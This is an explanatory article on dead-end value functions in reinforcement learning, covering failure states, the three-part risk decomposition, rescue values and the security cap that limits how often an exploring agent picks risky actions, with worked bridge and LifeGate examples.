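# Dead-end value functions and the security condition in reinforcement learning

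## What is a dead end, and why give it a value function of its own?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act to collect as much reward as possible. A dead end is a situation in which every course of action leads to failure, perhaps many steps later, although nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. An exploring agent can waste most of its training in dead ends, and in robotics or medicine, entering one can't be undone. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) proposed that an agent should learn this danger separately from its task, in a second "value function", and use it to limit risky actions.

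### An agent on a bridge

For example, an agent might need ten forward steps to cross a narrow bridge. At each step it can go forward, left or right, and a step left or right takes it over the edge. The fall lasts an unpredictable number of steps, during which the agent still chooses actions but they make no difference. Reaching the far bank earns a reward of 1, and everything else, including hitting the bottom of the ravine, earns 0.

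Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (each plank, each stage of a fall), a set of actions, a transition function T(s,a,s′) giving the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In a wind, for instance, a forward step might reach the next plank with probability 0.9 and go over the edge with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

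The agent's rule for acting is its policy, π(s,a), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Many designers make later rewards count for less, and the quantity to maximise is then the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Before the agent takes the first of its ten steps, the reward on the far bank is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, with γ = 0.9 and the full 1 with γ = 1.

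An action-value function, Q(s,a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. The optimal version, Q*, assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards, so an agent that knew Q* could act perfectly by picking the highest-valued action in each state. The Bellman equation ties each of these values to the values one step later:

Q*(s,a) = Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) ]

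An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. On a calm day, the last forward step has a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on back to the start.

Usually the agent does not know T and cannot solve the equation directly. Q-learning replaces the average with experience. After each step the agent looks at the reward r and the new state s′ and moves its old estimate a small fraction α of the way towards a fresh one:

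Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Over many attempts, the reward on the far bank spreads backwards along the bridge in this way. The estimates are stored in a table for small problems and computed by a neural network for large ones, as in the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains on a stored buffer of experiences. Q-learning is also "off-policy", meaning that the agent can learn the values of one way of behaving while it behaves in another, even at random.

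### Failure states and dead ends

An episode stops at a terminal state. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a Microsoft patent application on the same method, gives the fullest version of the 2019 work's definitions. A terminal state is desired if at least one transition into it earns a positive reward, and undesired if none does. The far bank is a desired terminal state, and the ravine floor is an undesired one, or failure state.

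The air below the bridge is a dead end rather than a terminal state, because the episode continues there. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri set three conditions for a dead end: no transition into the state earns a positive reward, no path from it contains a positive reward, and every path from it reaches an undesired terminal state with probability 1 within a bounded, possibly random, number of steps. Every state the agent can reach from a dead end is therefore also a dead end.

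Two years later Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, required only that failure be certain. If the agent could collect coins on the way down, the fall would be a dead end by the 2021 definition but not by the 2019 one. Each definition suits its purpose. The 2019 method steers an exploring agent away from dead ends, which is harmless only if they hold no reward worth finding. The 2021 study used hospital records and left the task reward unspecified, so a condition about positive rewards would have been meaningless.

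Research on automated planning uses a still looser definition. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as any state from which the agent cannot reach the goal. An agent that lands on a ledge halfway down, with no way up and no need to jump, is in a dead end by this definition but not by either of Fatemi's, because it can avoid failure for ever.

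An agent receives no signal when it enters a dead end. In the bridge problem, stepping off the edge earns a reward of 0, just as stepping forward does, and the agent can tell that something went wrong only when the episode ends. The fatal action may have come five steps earlier or fifty, and because falls vary in length, the agent cannot find it by counting backwards. Even reaching the ravine floor earns 0, so until the agent has crossed once, ordinary Q-learning gives the same value to walking on and stepping off.

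That first crossing may take a very long time. An agent choosing uniformly at random steps off within two moves in eight attempts out of nine, and it crosses once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 attempts. Fatemi and colleagues named this combination of many dead ends and distant reward the bridge effect. In the patent application's formal version, a problem has the bridge effect if, under uniformly random behaviour, the agent is less likely to reach a positive reward in N steps than to enter a dead end, for every N above 1. (Another passage of the application has "undesired terminal state" in place of "positive reward". That would cover almost any problem in which failure is slow to arrive, and the first wording fits the 2019 paper better.)

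### The trouble with penalties

The obvious remedy is to penalize failure in the task's own reward, say with −100 on the ravine floor. Designers often do this, and it can work, but the optimal policy can depend on the number they choose. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one route has a cost of 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, while another has a cost of 3 and always reaches the goal. If a dead end costs 4, the risky route has an expected cost of 1 + ½ × 4 = 3, the same as the safe one. The optimal agent therefore switches from the risky route to the safe one as the penalty rises past 4. Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to set the penalty, but they thought a guess was usually good enough, and a guess of 500 gave the right policy every time in their benchmark problems.

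How large the penalty must be depends on the environment. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a threshold beyond which an optimal agent minimises its chance of ending in an unsafe state. The threshold is higher when task rewards span a wider range, when episodes can take longer, and when the agent's actions have less control over the outcome. A designer who does not know the environment does not know the last two quantities. Choosing a very large penalty to be safe can slow learning, as it did in the paper's test on a grid with a lava square. *ROSARL* therefore has the agent estimate the penalty from its own value estimates as it learns.

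The task's discount adds a further distortion. Since nobody can mark the dead ends in advance, the penalty has to be placed at the failure state, and the discount shrinks its effect on the value of the action that caused the failure. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 counts for about 12 if failure comes 20 steps after that action and about 0.5 if it comes 50 steps after, though both actions are equally fatal. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in deterministic systems, a sufficient finite penalty always exists if there is an upper limit T on the time between losing control and failing, and that in theory any larger penalty also works. However, the bound it derives grows as 1/γᵀ, a factor of nearly 200 for γ = 0.9 and T = 50, and the paper warns that very large penalties can harm exploration and numerical stability.

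Their guarantee also covers only the case where the agent should take no avoidable risk. If a designer will tolerate a little risk, the best policy is generally randomised, for example taking the dangerous action a tenth of the time. No penalty makes that policy the only optimal one. In Massiani and colleagues' example, always taking the dangerous action is optimal if the penalty is below 10, and never taking it is optimal if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two scores the same, including a policy that is certain to fail.

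The underlying problem is that a penalised value combines several quantities, so nobody can read the chance of failure from it. A low value on a plank may mean a high chance of falling, a long walk to the reward, or a fall that ends so soon that discounting barely reduces its penalty.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) introduces a more refined penalty, called "intrinsic fear". Once a DQN agent learns to avoid catastrophes, it stops adding new examples of them to its replay buffer. As the old examples drop out, the network forgets them and the agent returns to dangerous states. A larger fixed penalty does not help, because the agent forgets that too. The method therefore trains a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a state leads to catastrophe within a set number of steps, the "fear radius".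 After each catastrophe, the agent stores the last few states of the episode, as many as the radius, in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from each buffer. The method then multiplies the model's output by a "fear factor" λ and subtracts the result from the Q-learning target.

Intrinsic fear worked well on a toy hill-climbing task, where agents that used it stopped dying within 14 runs while ordinary DQNs kept dying. On the Atari game Asteroids, it brought more reward and fewer deaths. On Seaquest, another Atari game, the agent scored more than a plain DQN but died about as often, and Lipton and colleagues suspected that it had found a way to exchange deaths for points. Any method that puts danger and reward on one scale allows that exchange. The fear factor λ, which sets the weight of danger relative to reward, also needed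 tuning, and was 40 on the hill and 0.5 on the Atari games. Lipton and colleagues proved that the agent loses at most λε in average return if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, so raising λ weakens the guarantee on task performance.

The fear radius matters even more for dead ends. On Cart-Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a fear model with a short radius in some runs predicted danger only over the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. It therefore detected dead ends only after the agent had entered them. A radius of 20 worked better there, but a designer has no obvious radius to choose when the number of moves between entering a dead end and failing varies. The fear model's output is also not a true frequency of failure, because half of its training examples are dangerous by construction, and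 the examples record what followed the agent's own past behaviour, including blunders that a better agent would have avoided.

### A second value function

The idea of separating danger from cost predates intrinsic fear. In 2012 Kolobov and colleagues studied problems where no finite penalty for a dead end is acceptable, such as climbing Everest. Their algorithms first maximise the probability of reaching the goal, then minimise cost among the policies that achieve that maximum, but they require known transition probabilities. Lipton and colleagues introduced intrinsic fear in 2016, which learned to predict danger from experience but fed the prediction back into the task reward. In 2019 Fatemi and colleagues also learned danger from experience but kept it separate from the task reward, in order to speed up exploration, and tested the method on games, including Montezuma's Revenge on the Atari.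 In 2021 Fatemi, Killian and colleagues applied the method to intensive-care records, where experimenting is not allowed, and added a companion function for good outcomes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues similarly argued that methods which judge safety by the task policy's behaviour become too cautious, and instead judged it by a policy trained only to be safe.

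The 2019 construction uses a copy of the decision process with the same states, actions and transition probabilities but different rewards. Entering a failure state gives a reward of −1, every other transition gives 0, and there is no discount. The action-value function of this copy is the dead-end value function, Q_D (q_e in the 2019 work). Because Q-learning is off-policy, the agent can learn Q_D and its task values from the same experience.

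On the bridge, once learning has converged, a sideways step has a Q_D of −1 whether the fall lasts five steps or fifty. On a calm day, a forward step has a Q_D of 0, since an agent that keeps going forward never falls. Neither number changes if the prize on the far bank rises from 1 to 1,000 or if the designer changes the task's discount. Values between −1 and 0 are minus the lowest probability of eventual failure that the agent can still achieve.

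Giving dead ends their own value function has drawbacks. The agent must learn two functions instead of one, and a neural network that learns Q_D from an ordinary replay buffer can forget old failures just as a DQN does. The designer also needs a rule that uses Q_D to limit what the agent may do, because Q_D doesn't affect the agent's choices automatically as a penalty does.

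## Why does a reward of minus one at failure turn values into probabilities?

In the copied decision process, where the only non-zero reward is the −1 at failure, an episode can earn only two totals. Failure ends the episode, so the agent collects the −1 at most once, and with γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards:

G = −1 if the episode ends in failure, and G = 0 if it does not

A longer fall only adds more zeros to the sum. (With a discount below 1, the total would also depend on when the agent failed.)

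### From returns to probabilities

A value is an expected return, which means an average over all the ways an episode could go, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, follows a fixed policy π afterwards, and fails with probability p. Then

Q^π(s,a) = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0 = −p

A value of −0.3 therefore means that 30% of such episodes fail.

This argument is older than the work on dead ends. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) define the risk of a state as the probability that a given policy ends in an "error state" from there. They assign a cost of 1 to an error and prove that the expected undiscounted cost equals the risk, because a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has an average of p. The proof requires that no episode incur the cost twice. Geibel and Wysotzki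 ensure this by adding a final state that follows every terminal state. They assign the cost to the transition out of the error state, so an error state itself has a risk of 1. In the dead-end construction, the agent receives the reward of minus one on entering a failure state, so the failure state has a value of 0 and only the states and actions before it have negative values.

The risk in Geibel and Wysotzki's proof belongs to one particular policy. The optimal dead-end value Q_D* assumes the best possible behaviour after the action, and "best" here means having the highest return. Since every return is −1 or 0, the highest average return belongs to the policy that fails least often:

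Q_D*(s,a) = max_π Q^π(s,a) = −min_π P(failure after taking a in s and then following π)

So −Q_D* is a lower bound on how often any agent fails after taking the action, and the true rate may be far higher. The first forward step on the calm ten-step bridge has a Q_D* of 0, but an agent that moves at random afterward must pick the right move nine times in a row to cross, and it falls in 19,682 out of 19,683 attempts.

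Like the fear model's, the predictions of a classifier trained on past episodes would reflect the mistakes made in them. If a random walker had produced the episodes, the classifier would predict almost certain failure from every plank except the last few. Q-learning avoids this through the "max" in its update, which values the next state by its best action even when the agent in the data chose a worse one. Fatemi and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason for learning a value function instead of predicting outcomes directly.

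### Three ways to fail after an action

A single number such as −0.7 does not show how the failure would come about. The action might doom the agent at once, or it might lead to a state that is merely dangerous. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the value splits into three parts:

−Q_D* = P_D + F_D + M_D

All four terms refer to the same action a in the same state s. P_D is the probability that the next state is a dead end, and F_D is the probability that it is a failure state. M_D is the probability that the next state is neither but the agent later fails despite acting as safely as possible.

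The proof uses the fact that V_D*(s), the highest Q_D* among the actions in state s, equals −1 exactly when s is a dead end. This holds because −V_D*(s) is the lowest failure probability the agent can achieve from s, and that probability is 1 exactly when every policy fails for certain, which is the 2021 definition of a dead end. Every action in a dead end therefore has a value of −1. A single action can also have a value of −1 in a perfectly safe state, such as stepping off the side of a plank on a calm day.

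The split then follows from the Bellman equation for the copied process:

Q_D*(s,a) = Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) [ r_D(s,a,s′) + V_D*(s′) ]

Here r_D is the reward of −1 or 0. Every possible next state s′ falls into one of four groups:

- If s′ is a dead end, the reward is 0 and V_D*(s′) is −1. These states contribute −P_D to the sum.
- If s′ is a failure state, the reward is −1 and nothing follows. These states contribute −F_D.
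- If s′ is a desired terminal state, the reward is 0 and nothing follows, so the contribution is 0.
- If s′ is any other state, the reward is 0 and V_D*(s′) is minus the lowest failure probability from there. Weighted by the chances of reaching them, these states contribute −M_D.

Adding the four contributions and changing the sign gives the formula.

Suppose an agent in state s can run, walk or wait. Running leads to a dead end with probability 0.5, to immediate failure with probability 0.1, and to a state u with probability 0.4. Walking leads to a dead end with probability 0.1 and to u with probability 0.9. Waiting always leads to u. The safest action in u fails with probability 0.25 and otherwise succeeds.

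| Action | P_D | F_D | M_D | Q_D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Walk | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | −0.325 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Waiting is the safest choice, so V_D*(s) = −0.25. All of the risk in waiting comes from u, and the agent can avoid u only by taking a greater risk first.

Because M_D is never negative, −Q_D* is at least as large as P_D + F_D. Together with the lower bound above, this places it between two other probabilities, for any policy π that the agent follows afterwards:

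P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) ≤ −Q_D*(s,a) ≤ P(failure after taking a in s and then following π)

Suppose a clumsy agent always picks an action in u that fails with probability 0.8. Its chance of failure is then 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 if it runs, 0.82 if it walks and 0.8 if it waits. The dead-end value of waiting suggests a risk of 0.25. That is higher than the chance that waiting itself dooms the agent, which is zero, but much lower than this agent's 0.8 chance of eventually failing.

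−Q_D* is never lower than the probability that the action leads directly to a dead end or to failure, and the limit on risky actions in the security condition depends on this. It can be lower than the probability that the episode eventually ends in failure, because it is calculated as if the agent makes no avoidable mistakes after that action. Fatemi and colleagues therefore call −Q_D* the "minimum probability of a negative outcome".

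### A gap between doomed and merely dangerous

Only certain failure has a value of exactly −1, and the gap theorem shows that a fixed threshold can detect it. In the 2021 version, there is a number δ_D between −1 and 0, the same for the whole problem, such that every action with a Q_D* below δ_D leads with probability 1 to a dead end or to immediate failure.

The proof is short if the problem has finitely many states and actions. Every action that is not certain to lead to a dead end or to failure has a lowest achievable failure probability below 1. There are finitely many of these probabilities, so the largest, Δ, is also below 1. None of these actions has a value below −Δ, so any threshold above −1 and no higher than −Δ separates these actions from the rest. In the example, if u has only the one action, Δ is 0.7 and any threshold between −1 and −0.7 works.

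The published proof has a small error here. It takes the maximum over all actions in states that are not dead ends, including a step off the side of a plank. That step fails with probability 1, which would make Δ equal to 1 and eliminate the gap. Leaving such actions out, as above, repairs the proof.

Problems with infinitely many states need an extra assumption. Suppose states are numbered 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the best available action in state n fails with probability 1 − 1/n. None of these states is a dead end, but their values get arbitrarily close to −1, so no threshold separates them from dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to continuous states, which is true of the three-part split but not of the gap.

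Even in a finite problem, the theorem does not give the threshold's location. The gap Δ depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, and according to the 2021 proof it may be very small. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, whose patent application has an earlier version of the theorem, add that the gap does not depend on how long a dead-end trajectory lasts. This is an advantage over a discounted penalty, which makes a longer fall look less serious. But the gap does depend on the length of the route to safety. Suppose a gale blows on the bridge, so that each forward step reaches the next plank with probability one half and otherwise sends the agent over the edge. The agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten steps, so if going forward is its best option, the first step has a Q_D* of about −0.999. A sideways step has a Q_D* of −1. On a bridge of twenty steps,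 the difference shrinks to about one millionth.

Such a small gap is hard to detect from experience. An agent that always went forward on the ten-step bridge would have about a 38% chance of failing a thousand attempts out of a thousand, and in that case its records would look the same as those from a dead end.

### Thresholds on the LifeGate grid

Fatemi and colleagues tested the theory on a small grid world called LifeGate, where they knew the location of every dead end. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. It aims to reach a "life gate" and avoid the "death gates". In the ordinary part of the grid, the agent's chosen move takes effect with probability 60%, and otherwise a drift pushes it one cell to the right. Grey walls block movement but do no harm. In a separate area of dead ends, the agent's choices have no effect. At each step there, it moves right with probability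 70% and stays put with probability 30%, until it reaches a death gate. The agent observes only its coordinates, so it gets no explicit signal when it enters this area.

If V is the true value of a dead-end cell and V′ is that of the cell to its right, then V = 0.7V′ + 0.3V, so V = V′ and the random delay has no effect on the value. For a cell next to a death gate, V = 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3V, which gives V = −1, so every cell further left in the dead-end area also has a value of −1. An ordinary cell immediately to the left of the area has a value of at most −0.4, because every action there has a 40% chance of drifting into the area.

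Fatemi and colleagues learned the values with tabular Q-learning and deliberately stopped before the values had fully converged. A threshold of −0.7 then separated dead ends from other states over most of the grid. It missed some dead ends in the top row of the area because their learned values had not yet fallen to −0.7. The researchers also suggested −0.2 as an early-warning threshold for dangerous positions from which the agent might still escape.

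The threshold was so far above −1 because learning was incomplete. The table started at 0, and Q-learning moves each entry only part of the way towards its target at each visit. With a step size of 0.1, for example, the learned value of an action that always causes immediate failure is −0.1 after one visit, and it takes 12 visits to fall below −0.7 and 44 to fall below −0.99. Actions further from the failure take longer because their targets are estimates that are also still being learned. A threshold near −1 would miss many real dead ends while the values are still falling.

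Raising the threshold can flag states and actions that are survivable. In the earlier example, running has a true value of exactly −0.7 and still leaves a 30% chance of success. A threshold of −0.7 suited LifeGate because few other cells had learned values that low, which the researchers could check against their own map. A designer who doesn't know where the dead ends are can't make that check, and the gap theorem doesn't replace it.

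### The rescue value

The 2021 method adds a second copy of the decision process for good outcomes. Reaching a desired terminal state earns +1, every other transition earns 0, and again there is no discount. By the same argument, the optimal value of an action in this copy, called the rescue value Q_R*, is the highest probability of success the agent can achieve after taking that action.

A state is a rescue state if at least one action in it has a Q_R* of 1. Some policy is then certain to succeed from that state, though others may fail, whereas every policy fails from a dead end. On a calm day every plank of the bridge is a rescue state, even though one careless step from it is fatal. In most cases a patient is in neither kind of state, according to Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, an article for general readers about the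 2021 work.

In the worked example, the agent succeeds from u with probability 0.75 at best. The rescue values are therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 for running, 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 for walking and 0.75 for waiting. Each is exactly 1 plus the corresponding dead-end value. This holds whenever every policy ends the episode with probability one and every ending counts as either success or failure. A policy that fails with probability p then succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the policy that fails least often also succeeds most often:

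Q_R*(s,a) = max_π (1 − p_π) = 1 − min_π p_π = 1 + Q_D*(s,a)

Here p_π is the failure probability under policy π.

The equality Q_R* = 1 + Q_D* may not hold if the agent can go on forever without reaching either outcome. An agent on a ledge halfway down the ravine never fails if it stays there, so its best action has a Q_D* of 0. If its only way out is a climb that succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in a fatal fall, its highest Q_R* is 0.6 rather than 1. Geibel and Wysotzki also note that the probability of reaching a goal is 1 minus the risk in episodic problems with goal states, but can be smaller in problems that need not end. The inequality Q_R* ≤ 1 + Q_D* always holds, because a policy's probabilities of success and failure can't add up to more than 1.

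The 2021 paper describes 1 + Q_D* as the "maximum hope of a positive outcome", but it assumes only that some path leads from every state to a terminal state. That assumption is too weak to support the description, since the ledge satisfies it. LifeGate may contain exceptions too. If a wall stands directly to the right of an ordinary cell, it blocks the drift, and an agent in that cell can stay there for ever by doing nothing. Intensive-care records avoid the problem, since every stay in the data ends in discharge or death.

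Robot planners also avoid it if they limit the number of steps. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) train a robot arm to pack a shelf, where one badly placed object can leave no room for the rest. Each attempt ends when the robot reaches the goal, runs out of steps or has no feasible action left. During training, a simulator explores a branching tree of possible plans, and a neural network learns to predict the fraction of branches below each action that end in success. In one stacking problem, stable placements of an object received search values of 0.944 and 0.917, and an unstable one received 0.25. The robot takes the action with the highest predicted success from a batch of candidates. It packed the shelf in 80% of simulated test runs, compared with 20% for the best rival method. The values contributed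 to this success. In a separate comparison with the policy held fixed, replacing an earlier value network with a better-trained one raised success from 40% to 66.7%. These values estimate success under the search that produced the tree, so they can be lower than Q_R*, the best achievable probability.

### Two estimates of one quantity

When Q_R = 1 + Q_D, a network trained to output Q_R learns the same information as one trained to output Q_D. In the 2021 hospital study, a red flag required a dead-end value below −0.25 and a rescue value below 0.75. With exact values these are the same test, because 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. On LifeGate the thresholds were −0.7 and 0.7. Any state that met the dead-end threshold would have an exact rescue value of at most 0.3, so the second test could never change the result. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that the rescue value is redundant if the designer knows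 Q_D* and a correct threshold. They use it to confirm a suspected dead end when the learned values may be wrong.

Two estimates of the same probability can differ. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares two estimates of a robot's chance of success. One comes from the value network inside PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This network is trained with a reward only at success and no discount. The other comes from a separate model trained explicitly to predict success, which was more accurate and gave better guidance for training the robot.

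A disagreement between Q_R and 1 + Q_D is therefore a sign that at least one network is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because they learn from the same records and can make the same mistakes. Deep Q-learning also tends to overestimate values, as Fatemi and colleagues point out, and in both networks an overestimate makes a state look safer than it is. Flagging a state only when both networks' values indicate danger reduces false alarms, but it misses any dead end that either network values as safe.

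## What is the security condition, and how does the learned value enforce it?

A dead-end value measures how dangerous an action is, but the agent still needs a rule for using it. In 2019 Fatemi and colleagues proposed a condition called "security", which limits how often an exploring agent may choose each action and tightens that limit as the danger grows. The agent can still try some risky routes, whereas an agent that always took the least dangerous action would never try one, even where every route to the reward carries some risk.

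### Two statements of the condition

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri give the 2019 version in their patent application. For every number λ between 0 and 1:

if P_D(s,a) ≥ 1 − λ, then π(s,a) ≤ λ

Here P_D is again the chance that the action leads to a dead end, and π the chance that the agent chooses it. In 2021 Fatemi and colleagues added F_D(s,a), the probability of immediate failure, and let λ stand for the danger instead of the permitted frequency:

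if P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) ≥ λ, then π(s,a) ≤ 1 − λ

For example, if a medical treatment leads to a dead end or to death more than 80% of the time, the policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

Exchanging λ and 1 − λ makes no substantive difference, but adding F_D does. Suppose the bridge from the earlier examples is so low that an agent stepping sideways lands on the ravine floor immediately. The agent then passes through no dead end, so P_D is 0 and the 2019 condition, read literally, allows it to step off every time, while the 2021 condition forbids it from ever doing so.

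Because the condition must hold for every λ, the strictest case is the one where λ equals the full danger, P_D + F_D. The 2021 condition therefore amounts to a single inequality for each action:

π(s,a) ≤ 1 − P_D(s,a) − F_D(s,a)

An agent usually can't check this inequality directly. It could estimate F_D by counting, since it observes when an episode ends in failure. To estimate P_D the same way, it would need to know which states are dead ends, and these are unmarked. Identifying them would require the transition probabilities of every state that might follow, which neither an agent playing a game nor a doctor treating a patient has.

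### From the condition to a cap

The dead-end value removes the need for that list. As the previous section showed, −Q_D* equals P_D + F_D + M_D, where M_D is the remaining risk of failing later despite acting as safely as possible. Suppose the agent never chooses an action with a probability above 1 + Q_D*. Then

π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D*(s,a) = 1 − P_D(s,a) − F_D(s,a) − M_D(s,a) ≤ 1 − P_D(s,a) − F_D(s,a)

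The last step holds because M_D is never negative. If P_D + F_D is at least λ, the right-hand side is at most 1 − λ, which is what the condition requires. The upper limit 1 + Q_D* does not contain λ, so an agent that stays within it satisfies the condition for every λ, without knowing P_D or F_D. Such an agent also satisfies the 2019 version, which is never stricter. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri call this limit the "security cap".

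In the earlier example, an agent could run, walk or wait, with dead-end values of −0.7, −0.325 and −0.25. The caps are therefore 0.3, 0.675 and 0.75. They add up to 1.725, so they are not yet a policy, whose probabilities must add up to 1. The patent application turns them into one by dividing each cap by their sum:

π(s,a) = [1 + Q_D(s,a)] / Σ_a′ [1 + Q_D(s,a′)]

| Action | Limit from the 2019 condition | Limit from the 2021 condition | Security cap | Probability after dividing by the sum |
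|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.174 |
| Walk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.391 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.435 |

The cap on each action is lower than the 2021 limit by exactly M_D, so it restricts even waiting, the safest action. Waiting never leads directly to a dead end or to failure, so the security condition lets the agent wait every time, but the cap lets it wait only 75% of the time. The agent must walk or run the other 25% of the time, which is more dangerous.

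Neither the patent application nor the 2021 paper calculates how the caps change the risk of failure. If the agent behaves as safely as possible after this one choice, it fails 25% of the time by always waiting, 26.9% under the safest policy the caps allow (waiting 75% of the time and walking otherwise), 35.8% under the policy in the table, and 42.5% by choosing uniformly at random. The caps therefore make a random explorer safer, but they make a perfectly cautious agent slightly less safe because it can't always wait.

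### Capping an existing policy

Fatemi and colleagues designed the cap to work with any exploration policy, not only a random one, but it has to be applied carefully. Suppose a task policy chooses running with probability 0.9 and each of the other two actions with probability 0.05. Cutting the probability of running to its cap of 0.3 leaves a total of 0.4. If the designer then divides each probability by that total, a common way to make them add up to 1, the probability of running rises to 0.75, well above the cap and also above the condition's limit of 0.4.

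The designer should instead give the missing 0.6 only to actions still below their caps. For instance, adding 0.3 each to walking and waiting gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35, all within the caps. This is always possible if the caps add up to at least 1.

### When no policy can comply

The caps can add up to less than 1 in some states, and then no policy satisfies the condition there. Suppose an agent has only two actions, and each leads to immediate failure with probability 0.6. The condition caps the probability of choosing each action at 0.4, so the two probabilities can add up to at most 0.8, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

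The published theorems are still true here, since they state only that a policy within the caps is secure. They do not prove that such a policy exists. In a state with n actions, the caps add up to n minus the sum of the risks, where an action's risk is −Q_D*. A policy can respect them all only if

n − Σ_a [−Q_D*(s,a)] ≥ 1, or equivalently, mean risk ≤ 1 − 1/n

A policy can satisfy the caps only if the mean risk is at most 0.5 with two actions, 0.8 with the five actions of the LifeGate grid, and 0.96 with 25 actions. The same calculation with P_D + F_D in place of −Q_D* shows when a policy can satisfy the 2021 condition itself. Sometimes a policy can satisfy the condition but not the caps. For example, if there are two actions and both lead to a state from which even the best agent fails 60% of the time, neither action causes failure or a dead end directly, so the condition allows any policy.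 But the caps are 0.4 each, so the two probabilities can't add up to 1.

Dividing by the sum does not solve the problem, because when the caps add up to less than 1, it raises every nonzero probability above its cap. With the two actions above, it turns 0.4 and 0.4 into 0.5 and 0.5. Division lowers the probabilities, and so keeps them within their caps, when the caps add up to more than 1.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri allow for one such case. In a dead end, every value is −1 and every cap is 0, so the formula would divide by zero. Their agent instead chooses uniformly at random, which does no harm there. In every other state they use the formula, and they say this guarantees a secure policy. The example with two actions contradicts this, since both values are −0.6 and the exception does not apply.

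Breaking the caps in this way can be the right choice. On the bridge in a gale, a forward step sends the agent over the edge half the time and a sideways step always does. The condition allows the agent to go forward at most half the time and never to go sideways, so no policy can satisfy it. On the first of ten steps, the caps are about 0.001 for going forward and 0 for each sideways step. Dividing by their sum gives going forward a probability of 1, which breaks the condition but is the best thing to do. In such states the formula still gives safer actions higher probabilities, but it no longer guarantees that the policy satisfies the condition.

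Making the caps stricter makes this problem more common. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaces the average return with the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk. This average is never higher than the ordinary one, so the new cap is never higher than 1 + Q_D and still satisfies the security condition.

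However, the new cap can be much lower. Every exact return is either −1 or 0. If an action fails with probability p, and p is at least α, the worst fraction α of outcomes are all failures and the cap is 0. If p is below α, the cap is 1 − p/α. With α = 0.1, which Killian and colleagues used on LifeGate, an action with a 5% chance of failure has a cap of 0.5, and running, walking and waiting all have caps of 0. This did not affect their results, because they used the values to flag danger rather than to choose actions. An agent controlled with such a cap would need a fallback for the many states where no policy can meet it.

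### A weak limit when there are many actions

When there are many actions, an agent can easily satisfy the condition while taking large risks. The 2021 hospital study had 25 treatments, which combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A policy that chooses uniformly among them gives each a probability of 0.04, so the cap affects that policy only when a treatment's risk exceeds 0.96.

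Suppose ten of the treatments lead to a dead end with probability 0.9 and the other fifteen are safe. The condition allows the policy to choose each dangerous treatment up to 10% of the time. The policy may therefore choose only dangerous treatments, which would lead the patient to a dead end 90% of the time. If the researchers had grouped the same ten treatments into a single action, the condition would have limited the whole group to 10%. The protection therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the actions.

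The worst case for a single step has a simple formula. Under the 2021 condition, the danger of each action, P_D + F_D, is at most 1 − π(s,a). Averaging the danger over the agent's choices gives

P(dead end or failure at the next step) ≤ Σ_a π(s,a) [1 − π(s,a)] = 1 − Σ_a π(s,a)² ≤ 1 − 1/n

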